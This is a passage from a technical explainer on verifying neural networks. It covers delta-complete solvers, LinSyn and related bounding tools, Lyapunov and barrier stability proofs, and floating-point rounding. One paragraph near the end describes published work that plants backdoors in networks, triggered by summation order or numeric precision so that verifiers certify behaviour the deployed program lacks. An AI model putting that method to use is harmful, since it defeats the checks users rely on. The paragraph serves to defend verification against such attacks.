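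A similar problem arises when a solver looks for a counterexample, even though it isn't minimising anything. *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization* (2017) shows that boxes can also cluster around points that nearly satisfy the constraints. For a sound line with little slack, the points near x = 0.914 are almost counterexamples.

### Slack sets the length of a proof, and δ limits a failed search

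When the slack is greater than δ, the solver can discard every box before the boxes are small enough for δ to stop the search. The length of the proof then depends on the slack, and lowering δ without changing the bound has little effect on running time.

If the line is false, some boxes always survive, and δ determines how narrow they must be before the solver stops splitting them. With δ = 10⁻⁷, a search that splits until the enclosure is no wider than δ needs about 25 halvings to reach such a box on the sigmoid line. The search may be quick, since dReal stops at the first surviving box. But if the line is wrong only in a tiny part of the region, the solver might first discard thousands of boxes around that part. LinSyn's initial estimate of the violation helps avoid such failed calls.

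Paulsen and Wang write that verification generally takes longer with a smaller δ. This holds for LinSyn partly because it uses δ to choose the shift. If its estimate of the violation is exact, the slack is 10⁻⁶ + 2δ. The table applies the box estimate to the sigmoid line for several values of δ.

| δ | Slack | Estimated boxes | Area added by the slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.002001 | 69 | 0.0090 |
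| 10⁻⁵ | 0.000021 | 670 | 0.000095 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0000012 | 2,800 | 0.0000054 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000001002 | 3,100 | 0.0000045 |

At LinSyn's δ of 10⁻⁷, most of the slack comes from the fixed margin of 10⁻⁶, so a smaller δ would hardly tighten the bound. A noticeably tighter bound would also require a smaller fixed margin, which would need a more accurate estimate of the violation.

Increasing δ to 10⁻⁵ would cut the estimated number of boxes by three quarters and raise the line by only 0.00002. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the later layers magnify the difference. Paulsen and Wang suggest that a larger δ might save time but report no experiments that vary it systematically.

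### LinSyn's results in 2022

Paulsen and Wang tested LinSyn on nine networks. Three classify digits and three classify photographs, with the same numbers of neurons as in the template experiments. The other three are LSTMs that label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They represent each word by 64 numbers and need bounds for 384 neurons per word.

The test procedure was also the same. It allowed changes of up to 8/255 for digits and 1/255 for photographs. For sentences, it allowed changes of 0.04, and only in the numbers representing the first word. The computer had an eight-core Intel i7-6700 processor and 32 GB of memory, and each tool could use up to six threads.

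The table compares LinSyn with AutoLiRPA (also written auto_LiRPA), the bound-propagation library that LinSyn is built into. It gives the share of correctly classified inputs that each tool certified and the total time.

| Network | AutoLiRPA, certified | AutoLiRPA, time | LinSyn, certified | LinSyn, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 34% | 15 s | 76% | 796 s |
| MNIST, GELU | 1% | 359 s | 72% | 814 s |
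| MNIST, log-log | 0% | 38 s | 24% | 867 s |
| CIFAR, Swish | 3% | 69 s | 35% | 1,077 s |
| CIFAR, GELU | 0% | 1,217 s | 31% | 1,163 s |
| CIFAR, log-log | 59% | 98 s | 69% | 717 s |
| LSTM, standard | 93% | 37 s | 91% | 1,074 s |
| LSTM, hard tanh | not supported | – | 64% | 2,300 s |
| LSTM, log-log | 16% | 1,072 s | 82% | 2,859 s |

The log-log function is 1 − e^(−eˣ), an S-shaped curve like the sigmoid. Hard tanh replaces the smooth curve of tanh with straight pieces.

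LinSyn certified more inputs than AutoLiRPA on every network that both tools could handle, except the standard LSTM. On that network, LinSyn certified slightly fewer inputs and took 29 times as long as AutoLiRPA, which finished in 37 seconds. POPQORN, a tool designed for this type of LSTM, certified 93% in 1,517 seconds, a little slower than LinSyn.

On the GELU digit network, LinSyn averaged about 3 milliseconds per pair of lines, using six threads. That time includes fitting the lines, propagating the bounds and running dReal, and the paper doesn't list the solver's share. All the results use δ = 10⁻⁷, so they show that the method was practical at that setting but can't confirm how its running time depends on slack.

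### Why bounding the whole function helped

Paulsen and Wang use Swish on [−1.5, 5.5] to show how much AutoLiRPA loses by bounding a function in pieces. AutoLiRPA first bounds the sigmoid factor, which we can call z:

0.11x + 0.35 ≤ z ≤ 0.22x + 0.51.

It then needs a lower bound on the product x · z. On this interval, x is at least −1.5 and z is at least about 0.18, so neither x + 1.5 nor z − 0.18 is negative. Their product can't be negative either, and multiplying it out gives

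x · z ≥ 0.18x − 1.5z + 0.27.

Because z has a negative coefficient, the library replaces it with its upper line, 0.22x + 0.51. The result is the lower bound −0.15x − 0.495. (The coefficients are rounded, so they are slightly off at the left end.)

This line slopes down, although Swish rises over most of the interval. At x = 5.5, Swish is about 5.48 and the line is at −1.32. The step that bounds the product treats x and z as independent, so it allows a large x with a small z.

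A single line can give a much tighter bound. The tangent to Swish at x = 1.66 stays below the function on the whole interval, and at the midpoint, x = 2, it is about 0.005 below it. LinSyn finds lines like this because it samples Swish as one function instead of bounding the sigmoid separately.

GELU suffers more from the splitting. The version that Paulsen and Wang used is

0.5x(1 + tanh(√(2/π)(x + 0.044715x³))),

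which contains x three times. Splitting it also takes time, and on the photographs AutoLiRPA was slower than LinSyn despite making no solver calls.

The standard LSTM uses products such as σ(x) · tanh(y), where x and y are separate inputs, so treating the factors as independent loses little. AutoLiRPA also already had good rules for the sigmoid and tanh, which leaves little for a solver to improve. When the log-log function replaces the sigmoid, AutoLiRPA certifies only 16%, probably because it has to bound two nested exponentials.

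### Newer ways to bound a general function

AutoLiRPA's 1% on GELU is outdated as a measure of what tools can do without a solver. In 2026, Kern and colleagues reran the digit and photograph benchmarks with newer tools. α-CROWN, which adjusts its lines to improve the final result, now has a hand-derived rule for GELU. Using its initial lines, before adjusting them, it certified 64 of 100 digit images in 6.7 seconds, while LinSyn certified 72 in 1,345 seconds.

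The table shows three of the digit networks. SLiR is the method of Kern and colleagues, and a dash means the tool didn't support the function.

| Method | GELU | Swish | LiSHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinSyn | 72 (1,345 s) | 76 (1,338 s) | – |
| Precomputed templates | 70 (183 s) | 74 (115 s) | 11 (114 s) |
| α-CROWN, initial lines | 64 (6.7 s) | 34 (9.8 s) | 0 (8.9 s) |
| α-CROWN, optimised | 70 (3,488 s) | 47 (3,959 s) | 9 (3,625 s) |
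| SLiR, initial lines | 72 (647 s) | 76 (567 s) | 81 (950 s) |
| SLiR, optimised | 75 (5,794 s) | 76 (5,860 s) | 86 (6,940 s) |

Each run used at most four processor cores. LinSyn's times are less certain than the others because Kern and colleagues had to replace one of its software libraries to run it.

For GELU, a hand-derived rule is by far the fastest option and certifies nearly as many images. α-CROWN still splits Swish and LiSHT into pieces, and bounding the whole function gives much better results for both. The precomputed templates are a good compromise on GELU and Swish but do badly on LiSHT.

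Optimising the lines is hard to combine with solver checks because each step changes the slopes, so the tool would need a new proof for every line. SLiR uses 40 steps per image, 20 each for the lower and upper output bounds. If LinSyn repeated its work at each step, the GELU run would take about 15 hours, compared with about an hour and a half for SLiR.

SLiR avoids the repeated proofs by separating the slope from the constant term. For any slope m, the upper line is sound if its constant term is at least the largest value of f(x) − mx on the interval. An exact formula gives that value for the sigmoid and a few other functions. For the rest, SLiR builds a sound upper envelope from short straight segments. It can then find the required constant term for each new slope by checking the ends of the segments, without returning to the original function.

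To build the envelope, SLiR needs a known limit L on how steeply the function can rise or fall. Between two sampled points, the function can't go above the peak where a line of slope L through the left point meets a line of slope −L through the right point. The program samples the function below the highest peak, which replaces that peak with two lower ones, and repeats until the upper bound is close enough to the function. *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* classifies this approach as order 1, so clustering can also occur. But the program can stop early and still return a valid, slightly looser bound.

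Making the lines slightly tighter doesn't seem to help much. Biktairov and Deshmukh's *SOL* also uses sampling, but is designed to produce lines that are provably close to the best possible. In results Kern and colleagues quote for six networks, SOL certified at most one more image per network than LinSyn. Choosing better slopes has a larger effect. When Kern and colleagues let SLiR's optimiser search a wider range of slopes, many of them useless, SLiR certified 79 images on the LiSHT digit network instead of 86. Using a less precise method to build the envelopes changed the result by at most two images on any digit network. So reducing a slack already around 10⁻⁶ is unlikely to make much difference on networks like these.

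Rules that a language model writes and a solver proves beforehand can also be tight. Gu and colleagues report that GPT-5's rules were as precise as handcrafted rules for every operation that already had one.

### Splitting a neuron's range

A tool can also improve its bounds by splitting a neuron's input range and using a different line on each part. On [−1, 3.5], the area between the sigmoid and its best single upper line is 0.28, even with no slack. Splitting the interval at 1.25 and using the best upper line on each side reduces the total area to 0.04.

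*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to networks with many kinds of nonlinear function. Its method, GenBaB, first tries ordinary bound propagation. If that fails, it chooses a neuron, splits its range in two and computes new bounds for each case. It discards the cases it can prove and keeps splitting the others until none remain or time runs out. The search resembles branch and prune, but it splits the ranges of neurons inside the network instead of the region on which a line must hold.

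Trying every neuron would take too long, so GenBaB reuses bounds from the initial attempt to estimate how much each split would help. It looks up where to split in a table, built in advance, of the points that gave the tightest lines. Preparing the table took 49 seconds for the sigmoid, 82 for GELU and 746 for a vision transformer. The two parts cover the whole range wherever the split falls, so a poor choice wastes time but can't make the result false. The table therefore needs no proof, unlike the precomputed templates.

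The next table compares the same verifier with and without splitting. Shi and colleagues removed images that basic bound propagation could prove and those for which an attack had found a counterexample. They gave the verifier up to 300 seconds for each remaining image. Network sizes are given as the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer.

| Network | Problems without a known counterexample | Proved without splitting | Proved with GenBaB |
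|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 × 500 | 100 | 27 | 39 |
| LSTM, 4 steps of 32 neurons | 100 | 16 | 20 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 72 |
| Power-grid planning | 22 | 16 | 22 |

The power-grid problems check whether a network's plan for running power plants meets physical constraints, which contain sines and products. GenBaB proved every problem that had no known counterexample.

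Much of the gain comes from choosing which neuron to split. On the sine network, splitting with an older selection method proved 9 problems. The new method raised this to 56, and adding the table of split points raised it to 60. Splitting helps less when the initial bounds are very loose. On a nine-layer sigmoid network for digits, splitting proved no additional images.

GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN, which Kern and colleagues list as the winner of the annual verification competition from 2021 to 2025. GenBaB still needs sound lines for each part of a split range, so it could use lines from LinSyn or SLiR. But combining it with a solver would be slow, because each split creates new intervals and so new lines to prove.

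Some networks learn their activation functions during training, so nobody can prepare a rule for them in advance. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) approximates each learned function by straight pieces with a known maximum error. It bounds the error of the whole network by a weighted sum of these errors, which lets it choose approximations that suit the network. It then computes the range of possible outputs, with the errors included, by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

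## Conditions that leave no room for slack

Some conditions hold with equality at a fixed point, so their slack there is zero and no choice of δ guarantees an "unsat" answer. They can't be moved to create slack, whereas a line above a curve can always be raised a little further. The main example is the set of conditions on a Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to prove that a system returns to rest after a disturbance.

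### Lyapunov functions

A dynamical system changes over time according to dx/dt = f(x), where x lists the state variables, such as a pendulum's angle and speed. A rest point is a state where f is zero, so a system that starts there stays there. We can choose coordinates that put it at x = 0. The rest point is stable if, for every distance τ > 0, however small, there is a distance r > 0 such that a system starting within r of the rest point never gets further than τ from it. It is asymptotically stable if systems that start close enough to it also converge to it over time.

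Simulation can't prove this, because there are infinitely many trajectories and they never end. A Lyapunov function V proves it without computing any of them. It behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which keeps falling until the pendulum hangs still. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, give the standard conditions for asymptotic stability:

- V(0) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 at every other x in the region;
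- V̇(x) < 0 at every other x in the region.

V̇ is the rate at which V changes along a trajectory. With one variable, it is f(x) times the slope of V, and with several, it is the sum of such products, one per variable.

Take the system dx/dt = −x + x³ for x between −0.5 and 0.5, with V = x². Then

V̇ = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x² + 2x⁴ = −2x²(1 − x²),

which is negative everywhere except at zero. All three conditions hold, so the rest point is asymptotically stable.

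### Why a smaller δ doesn't help

A solver would look for a counterexample, an x other than zero with V ≤ 0 or V̇ ≥ 0. None exists, but V and V̇ both approach zero as x does, so the formula weakened by δ always has solutions. For example, every x within 0.022 of zero satisfies V̇ ≥ −δ when δ = 0.001, and every x within 0.000022 does when δ = 10⁻⁹. Delta-sat is therefore a correct answer for every positive δ.

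Splitting the region into smaller boxes doesn't help. For V̇ = −2x² + 2x⁴ on a box [0, w], interval arithmetic puts −2x² in [−2w², 0] and 2x⁴ in [0, 2w⁴], so the upper bound on V̇ is 2w⁴. This is positive for every w > 0, so the solver can't rule out a violation on the box that touches zero, however small that box is.

Adding a constant to V doesn't create slack either. It leaves the slope of V unchanged, so V̇ stays the same, and V(0) is no longer zero. The user can't lower V̇ separately, because V and f determine it.

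The solver's conservative answer is justified. The system dx/dt = 10⁻⁶x − x³ has an unstable rest point at zero. Nearby states drift away and settle at 0.001 or −0.001. With V = x², V̇ is positive at every nonzero state between those two, but it never exceeds 5 × 10⁻¹³. A check with a tolerance coarser than that can't distinguish this system from a stable one.

### Stability outside a small ball

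Sicun Gao, James Kapinski and five co-authors published a repair in 2019 that requires slightly less than stability. A system is ε-stable if it meets the definition of stability for every τ of at least ε. At distances less than ε from the rest point, it may do anything, including oscillate forever. Kong's *Artifact evaluation* explains how to rerun the proofs. The page is dated 2018, which must be a mistake.

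Leaving a small ball around the rest point out of the check is not enough to prove stability. For example, in the system dx/dt = x, every trajectory that starts away from zero moves farther away. The function V = x²/(0.01 + x²)² is zero at the rest point and positive elsewhere. Beyond a distance of 0.1 from zero, V decreases with distance, so it falls along every trajectory there. A solver that excludes all x within 0.2 of zero would correctly find no counterexample, although the system is unstable.

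An ε-Lyapunov function has to meet conditions on two nested balls, an outer one of radius ε and an inner one of smaller radius ε′. There must be positive constants α, β and γ, with β less than α, such that

- V ≥ α everywhere outside the outer ball;
- V ≤ β everywhere inside the inner ball;
- V̇ ≤ −γ everywhere outside the inner ball.

These conditions prove ε-stability by contradiction. Suppose a trajectory starts in the inner ball and later reaches the edge of the outer one. V was at most β when the trajectory last crossed the inner edge, and must be at least α when it reaches the outer edge. But V decreases throughout the region between the two edges, so the trajectory can't reach the outer edge. It may leave the inner ball, but it must return each time because V can't keep falling by γ per unit of time indefinitely.

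The table applies the conditions to the first example, −x + x³ with V = x², using ε = 0.1 and ε′ = 0.05.

| Condition | Distance from zero | Least favourable value | Constant | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V ≥ α | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.0100 | α = 0.008 | 0.0020 |
| V ≤ β | 0 to 0.05 | 0.0025 | β = 0.0045 | 0.0020 |
| V̇ ≤ −γ | 0.05 to 0.5 | −0.0050 | γ = 0.002 | 0.0030 |

Every slack is above dReal's default δ of 0.001, so the solver must return unsat for all three counterexample queries. This holds only if each region is given as a range for x, which dReal doesn't loosen. With several variables, the edge of a ball is itself a constraint that dReal loosens, so the slack must be large enough to cover that as well.

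Suitable values of α and β exist if the smallest V outside the outer ball is positive and exceeds the largest V inside the inner ball. A suitable γ exists if the largest V̇ outside the inner ball is negative. The user therefore doesn't have to guess these constants and only needs to find ε′, for which a binary search is enough.

### Delta-strengthening and robust formulas

Delta-weakening loosens the formula that describes a counterexample. The matching operation on the condition we want to prove is delta-strengthening, which tightens every inequality by δ, so t > 0 becomes t > δ. The strengthened condition fails exactly when the weakened counterexample formula has a solution. An unsat result for the formula therefore corresponds to "true" (the condition holds), and delta-sat corresponds to "delta-false" (the strengthened condition fails).

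A formula is δ-robust if it and its strengthening are both true or both false. The ordinary Lyapunov conditions, when true, are not robust for any δ, because strengthening turns V̇ < 0 into V̇ < −δ, which fails close to the rest point. The ε-Lyapunov conditions are robust for some δ. If they hold with α, β and γ, the strengthened versions hold with α − δ, β + δ and γ − δ, provided δ is small compared with γ and with the gap between α and β. Moving the edges of the balls very slightly changes little, because V and V̇ are continuous.

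By the soundness theorem, if a delta-complete solver confirms the conditions, V is an ε-Lyapunov function and the system is ε-stable, because "true" is an exact answer. By the relative-completeness theorem, if V is an ε-Lyapunov function, the solver must confirm it at some δ and at every smaller one. The strengthened conditions are also true at such a δ, so "delta-false" would be wrong. The completeness is relative because somebody still has to supply V. The theorem also doesn't give δ in advance, so the solver may reject V because V is wrong or because δ is too large.

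Abou El Wafa and Platzer's *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) obtains robustness from the form of a formula, without using a δ. Their example of a fragile formula is −x² ≥ x², which is true only at x = 0. To exclude such cases, they require strict inequalities in claims and non-strict ones in assumptions.

Their rule also identifies the fault in the Lyapunov conditions. The condition "If x ≠ 0, then V̇ < 0" assumes that x is strictly above or below zero, which the rule forbids. The rule allows "If x is at least ε′ from zero, then V̇ < 0", whose assumption describes a closed region. If a continuous function is negative throughout a closed, bounded region, its largest value there is also negative, and the slack is the distance between that value and zero.

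### Polynomial examples in dReal

The candidate Lyapunov functions in the 2019 experiments came from simulations. Each had the form V = zᵀPz, where z lists products of the state variables and P is a matrix of constants. One test used the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, a standard system with two state variables. For this system, V was a polynomial of degree six, and dReal proved that V is an ε-Lyapunov function for ε = 10⁻¹².

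A ball this small requires an even smaller δ. If V behaves like x² near the rest point, its value at a distance of 10⁻¹² is 10⁻²⁴, and the gap between α and β must be smaller than that. The stability proofs used δ = 10⁻²⁰ for a jet-engine model and δ = 10⁻⁵⁰ for a pendulum. Double-precision numbers can be this small because they store the exponent separately.

The search can still be short. In the one-dimensional example, repeated halving towards zero produces boxes [r, 2r]. On such a box, the computed upper bound on V̇ is −2r² + 32r⁴, which is negative for every r below 0.25. Each halving therefore settles half of the remaining interval, and about 40 boxes on each side of zero reach down to 10⁻¹².

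The same team used dReal to prove safety with barrier functions. A barrier function B is at most zero at the system's starting states, and the system must never reach states where B is positive. The usual condition applies on the surface B = 0, which has no thickness and so leaves no slack. An ε-barrier requires the system to start where B ≤ −ε and B to fall at some minimum rate wherever B = −ε. This leaves a belt between −ε and zero that the system never enters. For the Van der Pol system, with ε = 10⁻⁵ and δ = 10⁻⁴, dReal proved that the surface V = 90 is such a barrier. The surface V = 110 can't be one, because it extends beyond the loop that encloses the stable region.

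The largest example was a car engine's fuel control system, with four state variables: the pressure in the intake manifold, the air–fuel ratio relative to its ideal value, and two values inside the controller. Its barrier combines 14 monomials of degree one or two. The proof covers safety but not stability. Kong reports that rebuilding the benchmark and running all the stability and barrier proofs takes about six minutes on a laptop with a six-core 2.9 GHz processor.

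### A separate proof near the rest point

Epsilon-stability does not constrain the system's behaviour inside the ball of radius ε. For example, the unstable system dx/dt = 10⁻⁶x − x³ is ε-stable for every ε above 0.001. If x is a position in metres and ε is 10⁻¹², the unconstrained region is smaller than an atom and hardly matters, but it might matter if ε is 0.1.

A second, local proof can cover the ball. Near the rest point, f(x) is a linear part Ax plus a remainder g(x). If the linear part is stable on its own, solving the linear equation AᵀP + PA = −Q, for a positive definite matrix Q such as the identity, gives a function V = xᵀPx with

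V̇ = −xᵀQx + 2xᵀPg(x).

If g(x) is never larger than c times the distance from zero, and 2c‖P‖ is less than the smallest eigenvalue of Q, then V̇ is negative everywhere except at the rest point. Both terms of V̇ shrink at least as fast as the squared distance, so dividing by that square removes the zero at the rest point. The solver only has to check that the slope of g stays below c. This condition has slack because the slope of g is zero at the rest point.

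In the example, A = −1 and g(x) = x³, and we can take P = 1 and Q = 2. The proof then requires c < 1. Within 0.1 of zero, the slope of g is at most 0.03, so the slack is at least 0.97. The local proof shows that trajectories starting in the ball of radius 0.1 around zero converge to the rest point, and the outer proof shows that trajectories from further away enter the ball.

This method needs a stable linear part. It fails on dx/dt = −x³, which is stable but has no linear part. The linear part of dx/dt = 10⁻⁶x − x³ is unstable, and the method correctly finds no suitable P.

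Platzer and Qian (2026), in *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization*, divide time in a similar way. They prove safety for systems whose starting states may touch the unsafe ones, leaving no margin at time zero. In one example, a point starts at rest at position zero and accelerates at a constant rate, and its position must never be negative. Any constant downward drift would make the position negative at first, so a numerical check with a fixed error can't succeed. Their proofs use exact algebra for a short initial period, until the system is clearly safe, and then use numerical approximation.

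### Neural networks as Lyapunov functions

Engineers can train a neural network to serve as V instead of looking for a polynomial. Chang and colleagues trained V together with a controller, the rule that sets a motor or steering angle from the current state. Their V was a network with two layers of tanh neurons, and the controller was almost always linear. Training reduces the average violation of the Lyapunov conditions on sampled states. dReal then searches the whole region for a violation, and any state it returns joins the samples for the next round, until dReal returns unsat. A false alarm only adds another sample. *LyZNet* (2024) is a Python tool that also combines learning and verification.

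These queries are much harder than checking a line against one activation function. The formula contains the whole network, and each state variable feeds every neuron in the first layer. V̇ also contains the derivatives of the tanh functions, multiplied by f. The repeated occurrences of the state variables widen the enclosures, and each extra variable multiplies the number of boxes.

The table shows the running times from the paper, evidently in seconds.

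| System | State variables | Learning | dReal | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Ducted fan (hovering aircraft) | 6 | 1,455 | 51 | 0.01 |
| Two-link balancing robot | 4 | 6,000 | 458 | 0.01 |

dReal took nine times as long on the robot as on the aircraft, even though the robot has two fewer state variables, so its running time depends on more than their number.

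The guarantees are weaker than stability. The formula ignores states whose squared variables add up to less than ε. For the pendulum, this is a ball of radius 0.2, which includes tilts of up to 11 degrees. The formula also has no counterpart to α and β, so an unsat answer alone doesn't rule out a misleading V like the one for dx/dt = x. For the aircraft and the robot, Chang and colleagues relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so an unsat answer proves only the relaxed conditions.

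### Bound propagation for whole control systems

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses α,β-CROWN instead of an SMT solver. It treats time as a series of steps and requires V to fall by at least a fixed fraction at each one. V is the absolute difference between a network's output at x and at the rest point, plus a weighted distance from the rest point. This definition makes V zero at the rest point and positive elsewhere, so the verifier has to check only that V falls.

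α,β-CROWN works on boxes, but a box is rarely the right region for a stability proof. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in the box and then certified the largest set of the form V < ρ that fits inside. Yang and colleagues require V to fall, and the next state to stay in the box, only where V < ρ. In a small example with V equal to the squared distance, the older method certifies a disc of radius 1, and the new one certifies the whole square around it. On a model of a drone, attacks always found violations of the older condition during training, so there was nothing to verify.

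The condition still holds with equality at the rest point. Yang and colleagues adjusted the search so that it tends to split boxes at that point. A one-dimensional case shows why this can help. Suppose each step halves x, V is the distance from zero, and V must fall by at least 10% per step, so the condition is 0.9V(x) − V(0.5x) ≥ 0. On a box that extends to both sides of zero, separate bounds on the two terms can't prove this. If the box is split at zero, V equals x on [0, w], so the left-hand side is 0.4x, which is never negative there. In exact arithmetic, linear bounds that meet at zero can prove a non-strict condition with no slack.

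Verification time rises steeply with the size of the state. When the controller receives only sensor readings, a second network estimates the state, and the estimation errors become additional variables.

| System | State variables, including errors | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 94 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.1 hours |
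| The same drone with a distance sensor | 8 | 8.9 hours |

Yang and colleagues also timed α,β-CROWN against the mixed-integer verifier from *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023), using networks trained by that paper's method. The older verifier was faster on a pendulum, taking 7.8 seconds while α,β-CROWN took 11.3, most of it spent starting up. α,β-CROWN was faster on a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, taking 129 seconds to the older verifier's 448. It was also faster on an aircraft with six state variables, taking 217 seconds to the older verifier's 1,935. The older verifier had skipped parts of the aircraft's region, and its corrected version failed on that problem.

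dReal took 0.6 seconds on a pendulum and α,β-CROWN took 33, but the networks, controllers and conditions differed, so these times don't show how much faster bound propagation is than dReal. The size of the systems each approach has handled is better evidence. Yang and colleagues report that Chang and colleagues' method ran into errors and reproducibility problems beyond two state variables, while Yang and colleagues' own method handled eight. They call eight moderate and leave controllers that work from camera images to future research.

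*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* attributes the better scaling mainly to graphics processors, which can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once. For systems in continuous time, the software adds operations to the network that calculate V's slope, and bounds them like any others. The tutorial excludes the neighbourhood of the rest point by using levels of V instead of balls. The verifier checks that V falls wherever it lies between c₁ and c₂, and that no trajectory with V ≤ c₂ leaves through the side of the box. Every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ then reaches V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. As with ε-stability, the check does not determine how trajectories behave inside the smaller set.

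In a simplified discrete-time example, the tutorial uses a tolerance instead. The software accepts only strict inequalities, which fail at the rest point, so the user asks it to prove that V(next state) − 0.9V(x) is below 10⁻⁶. Unlike dReal's δ, this tolerance loosens the claim being proved. The answer "verified" then guarantees that V shrinks towards 10⁻⁵ or less, but not that the system reaches the rest point, because at that level the permitted error of 10⁻⁶ can cancel the 10% fall.

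## Bounds proved over the reals and networks run in floating point

An "unsat" answer from dReal proves that a line lies above the sigmoid at every real number in the region. Computers run neural networks in floating point, though, and most verifiers also calculate that way. A certificate can therefore be false even if every line in it is sound. It involves three separate objects:

- The function over the reals is the exact sigmoid, compared with a line whose coefficients are exact. A dReal proof concerns only this object. dReal uses floating point internally, but it rounds outwards, so its answer holds for the exact function.
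- The verifier's own calculation combines thousands of lines into one bound on the margin, usually with ordinary rounding.
- The deployed program is the code that runs the trained network, with its own number format and its own order of operations.

In LinSyn, for example, dReal checks each line, but the auto_LiRPA library combines the lines. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, which uses the same library, among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

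### Rounding and the order of additions

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Rounding to the nearest one changes a result by at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its size, unless the result is extremely small or too large for the format. The absolute error grows with the number's size, since neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart between 0.5 and 1 but 0.0625 apart near one million.

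Floating-point addition rounds each result, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Just above 2²⁴, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 therefore rounds back to 2²⁴, and adding another 1 still gives 2²⁴. Adding the two 1s first gives the correct sum, 2²⁴ + 2. A neuron may add hundreds of products, and software chooses the order to suit the hardware, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

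Outward rounding does not solve this problem. If a verifier adds the two 1s first, its interval contains only the exact sum, 2²⁴ + 2, but a program that adds from left to right returns 2²⁴. An interval calculation encloses the exact result and the result of a program that performs the same operations in the same order and format, but it may miss the result of a program that uses a different order.

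An attacker can exploit such differences. Murray describes work by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), who planted backdoors in networks that are triggered by the computing environment, such as the order of summation or the precision, instead of a special input. For example, evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. A network can compute this expression from its weights and use the result to switch on a hidden part. A verifier working in 64-bit arithmetic could then certify behaviour that the 32-bit program doesn't have.

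### A rounding budget for the sigmoid line

After LinSyn's shift, the example line is y = 0.2043184x + 0.5270722, with a slack of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ on [−1, 3.5]. Storing it in 32-bit format changes the slope by at most 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ and the constant by at most 3.0 × 10⁻⁸. Since x is never more than 3.5 from zero, the line moves by at most

3.5 × 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ + 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 5.6 × 10⁻⁸.

This is less than 5% of the slack, so the stored line is still sound. Storing the line in either of the two common 16-bit formats can move it much further. Float16 has 11 significant binary digits, and bfloat16 has 8 because it uses more of its bits for the exponent.

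| Format | Largest possible movement | Actual movement at x = 0.914 | Slack after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ | −5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float16 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | −1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | −1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| bfloat16 | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | +7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |

Rounding the line to float16 makes it an invalid bound. Rounding to bfloat16, which is coarser, happens to raise the line where it is closest to the curve, so the bound still holds. Unless a tool checks the rounded line again, it has to assume that rounding moved the line by the largest possible amount.

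The deployed sigmoid also has rounding errors, because a program that computes 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rounds the exponential, the sum and the quotient. If its exponential is accurate to one unit in the last binary digit, the 32-bit result is wrong by at most about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ on this region. This error and the error from storing the line together use about a seventh of the slack, so the stored line also lies above the 32-bit sigmoid if both receive the same x.

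### Rounding a bound safely

One safe method is to round the coefficients before proving the bound. The tool converts them to the verifier's number format, then gives dReal exactly those values. The 32-bit slope is 13,711,576/2²⁶, which the tool can pass as a fraction. If dReal rejects the rounded line, the tool raises the constant to the next number in the format and tries again. In float16, this changes the constant from 0.52685547 to 0.52734375, which makes the false line sound, with a slack of 0.0003.

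Rounding both coefficients up without a new proof is not always safe, because the region includes negative values of x, where increasing the slope lowers the line.

The other method is to prove a minimum slack, s₀, and then round within it. The user asks dReal for a solution to

−1 ≤ x ≤ 3.5 and σ(x) + s₀ > ax + b.

An "unsat" answer proves that the line is at least s₀ above the curve everywhere. If rounding changes the slope by Δa and the constant by Δb, the line stays sound as long as

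3.5|Δa| + |Δb| ≤ s₀.

With s₀ = 10⁻⁶, the example line has 2 × 10⁻⁷ to spare. That is twice LinSyn's δ, so dReal must return unsat, and the proof allows for 32-bit storage. The usual query, without s₀, would not be enough because it proves only that the line isn't below the curve, and LinSyn's figure of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ relies on an optimiser's estimate of the violation.

Rounding first gives tighter bounds in coarse formats. Proving a minimum slack s₀ lets one proof cover several formats, but float16 would need an s₀ of about 0.00046 in this example.

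The proof applies only to inputs in [l, u], so the verifier must also round l down and u up. If it rounds u down, the neuron may receive an input above the rounded value, where the linear bound has not been proved.

### Checking the program itself

If a function takes one 32-bit floating-point input, a computer can test every input. The interval [−1, 3.5] contains about 2.1 billion such numbers, few enough to test in minutes. Testing them all proves the bound for one program, including its implementation of the exponential function, but not for the reals or for another maths library.

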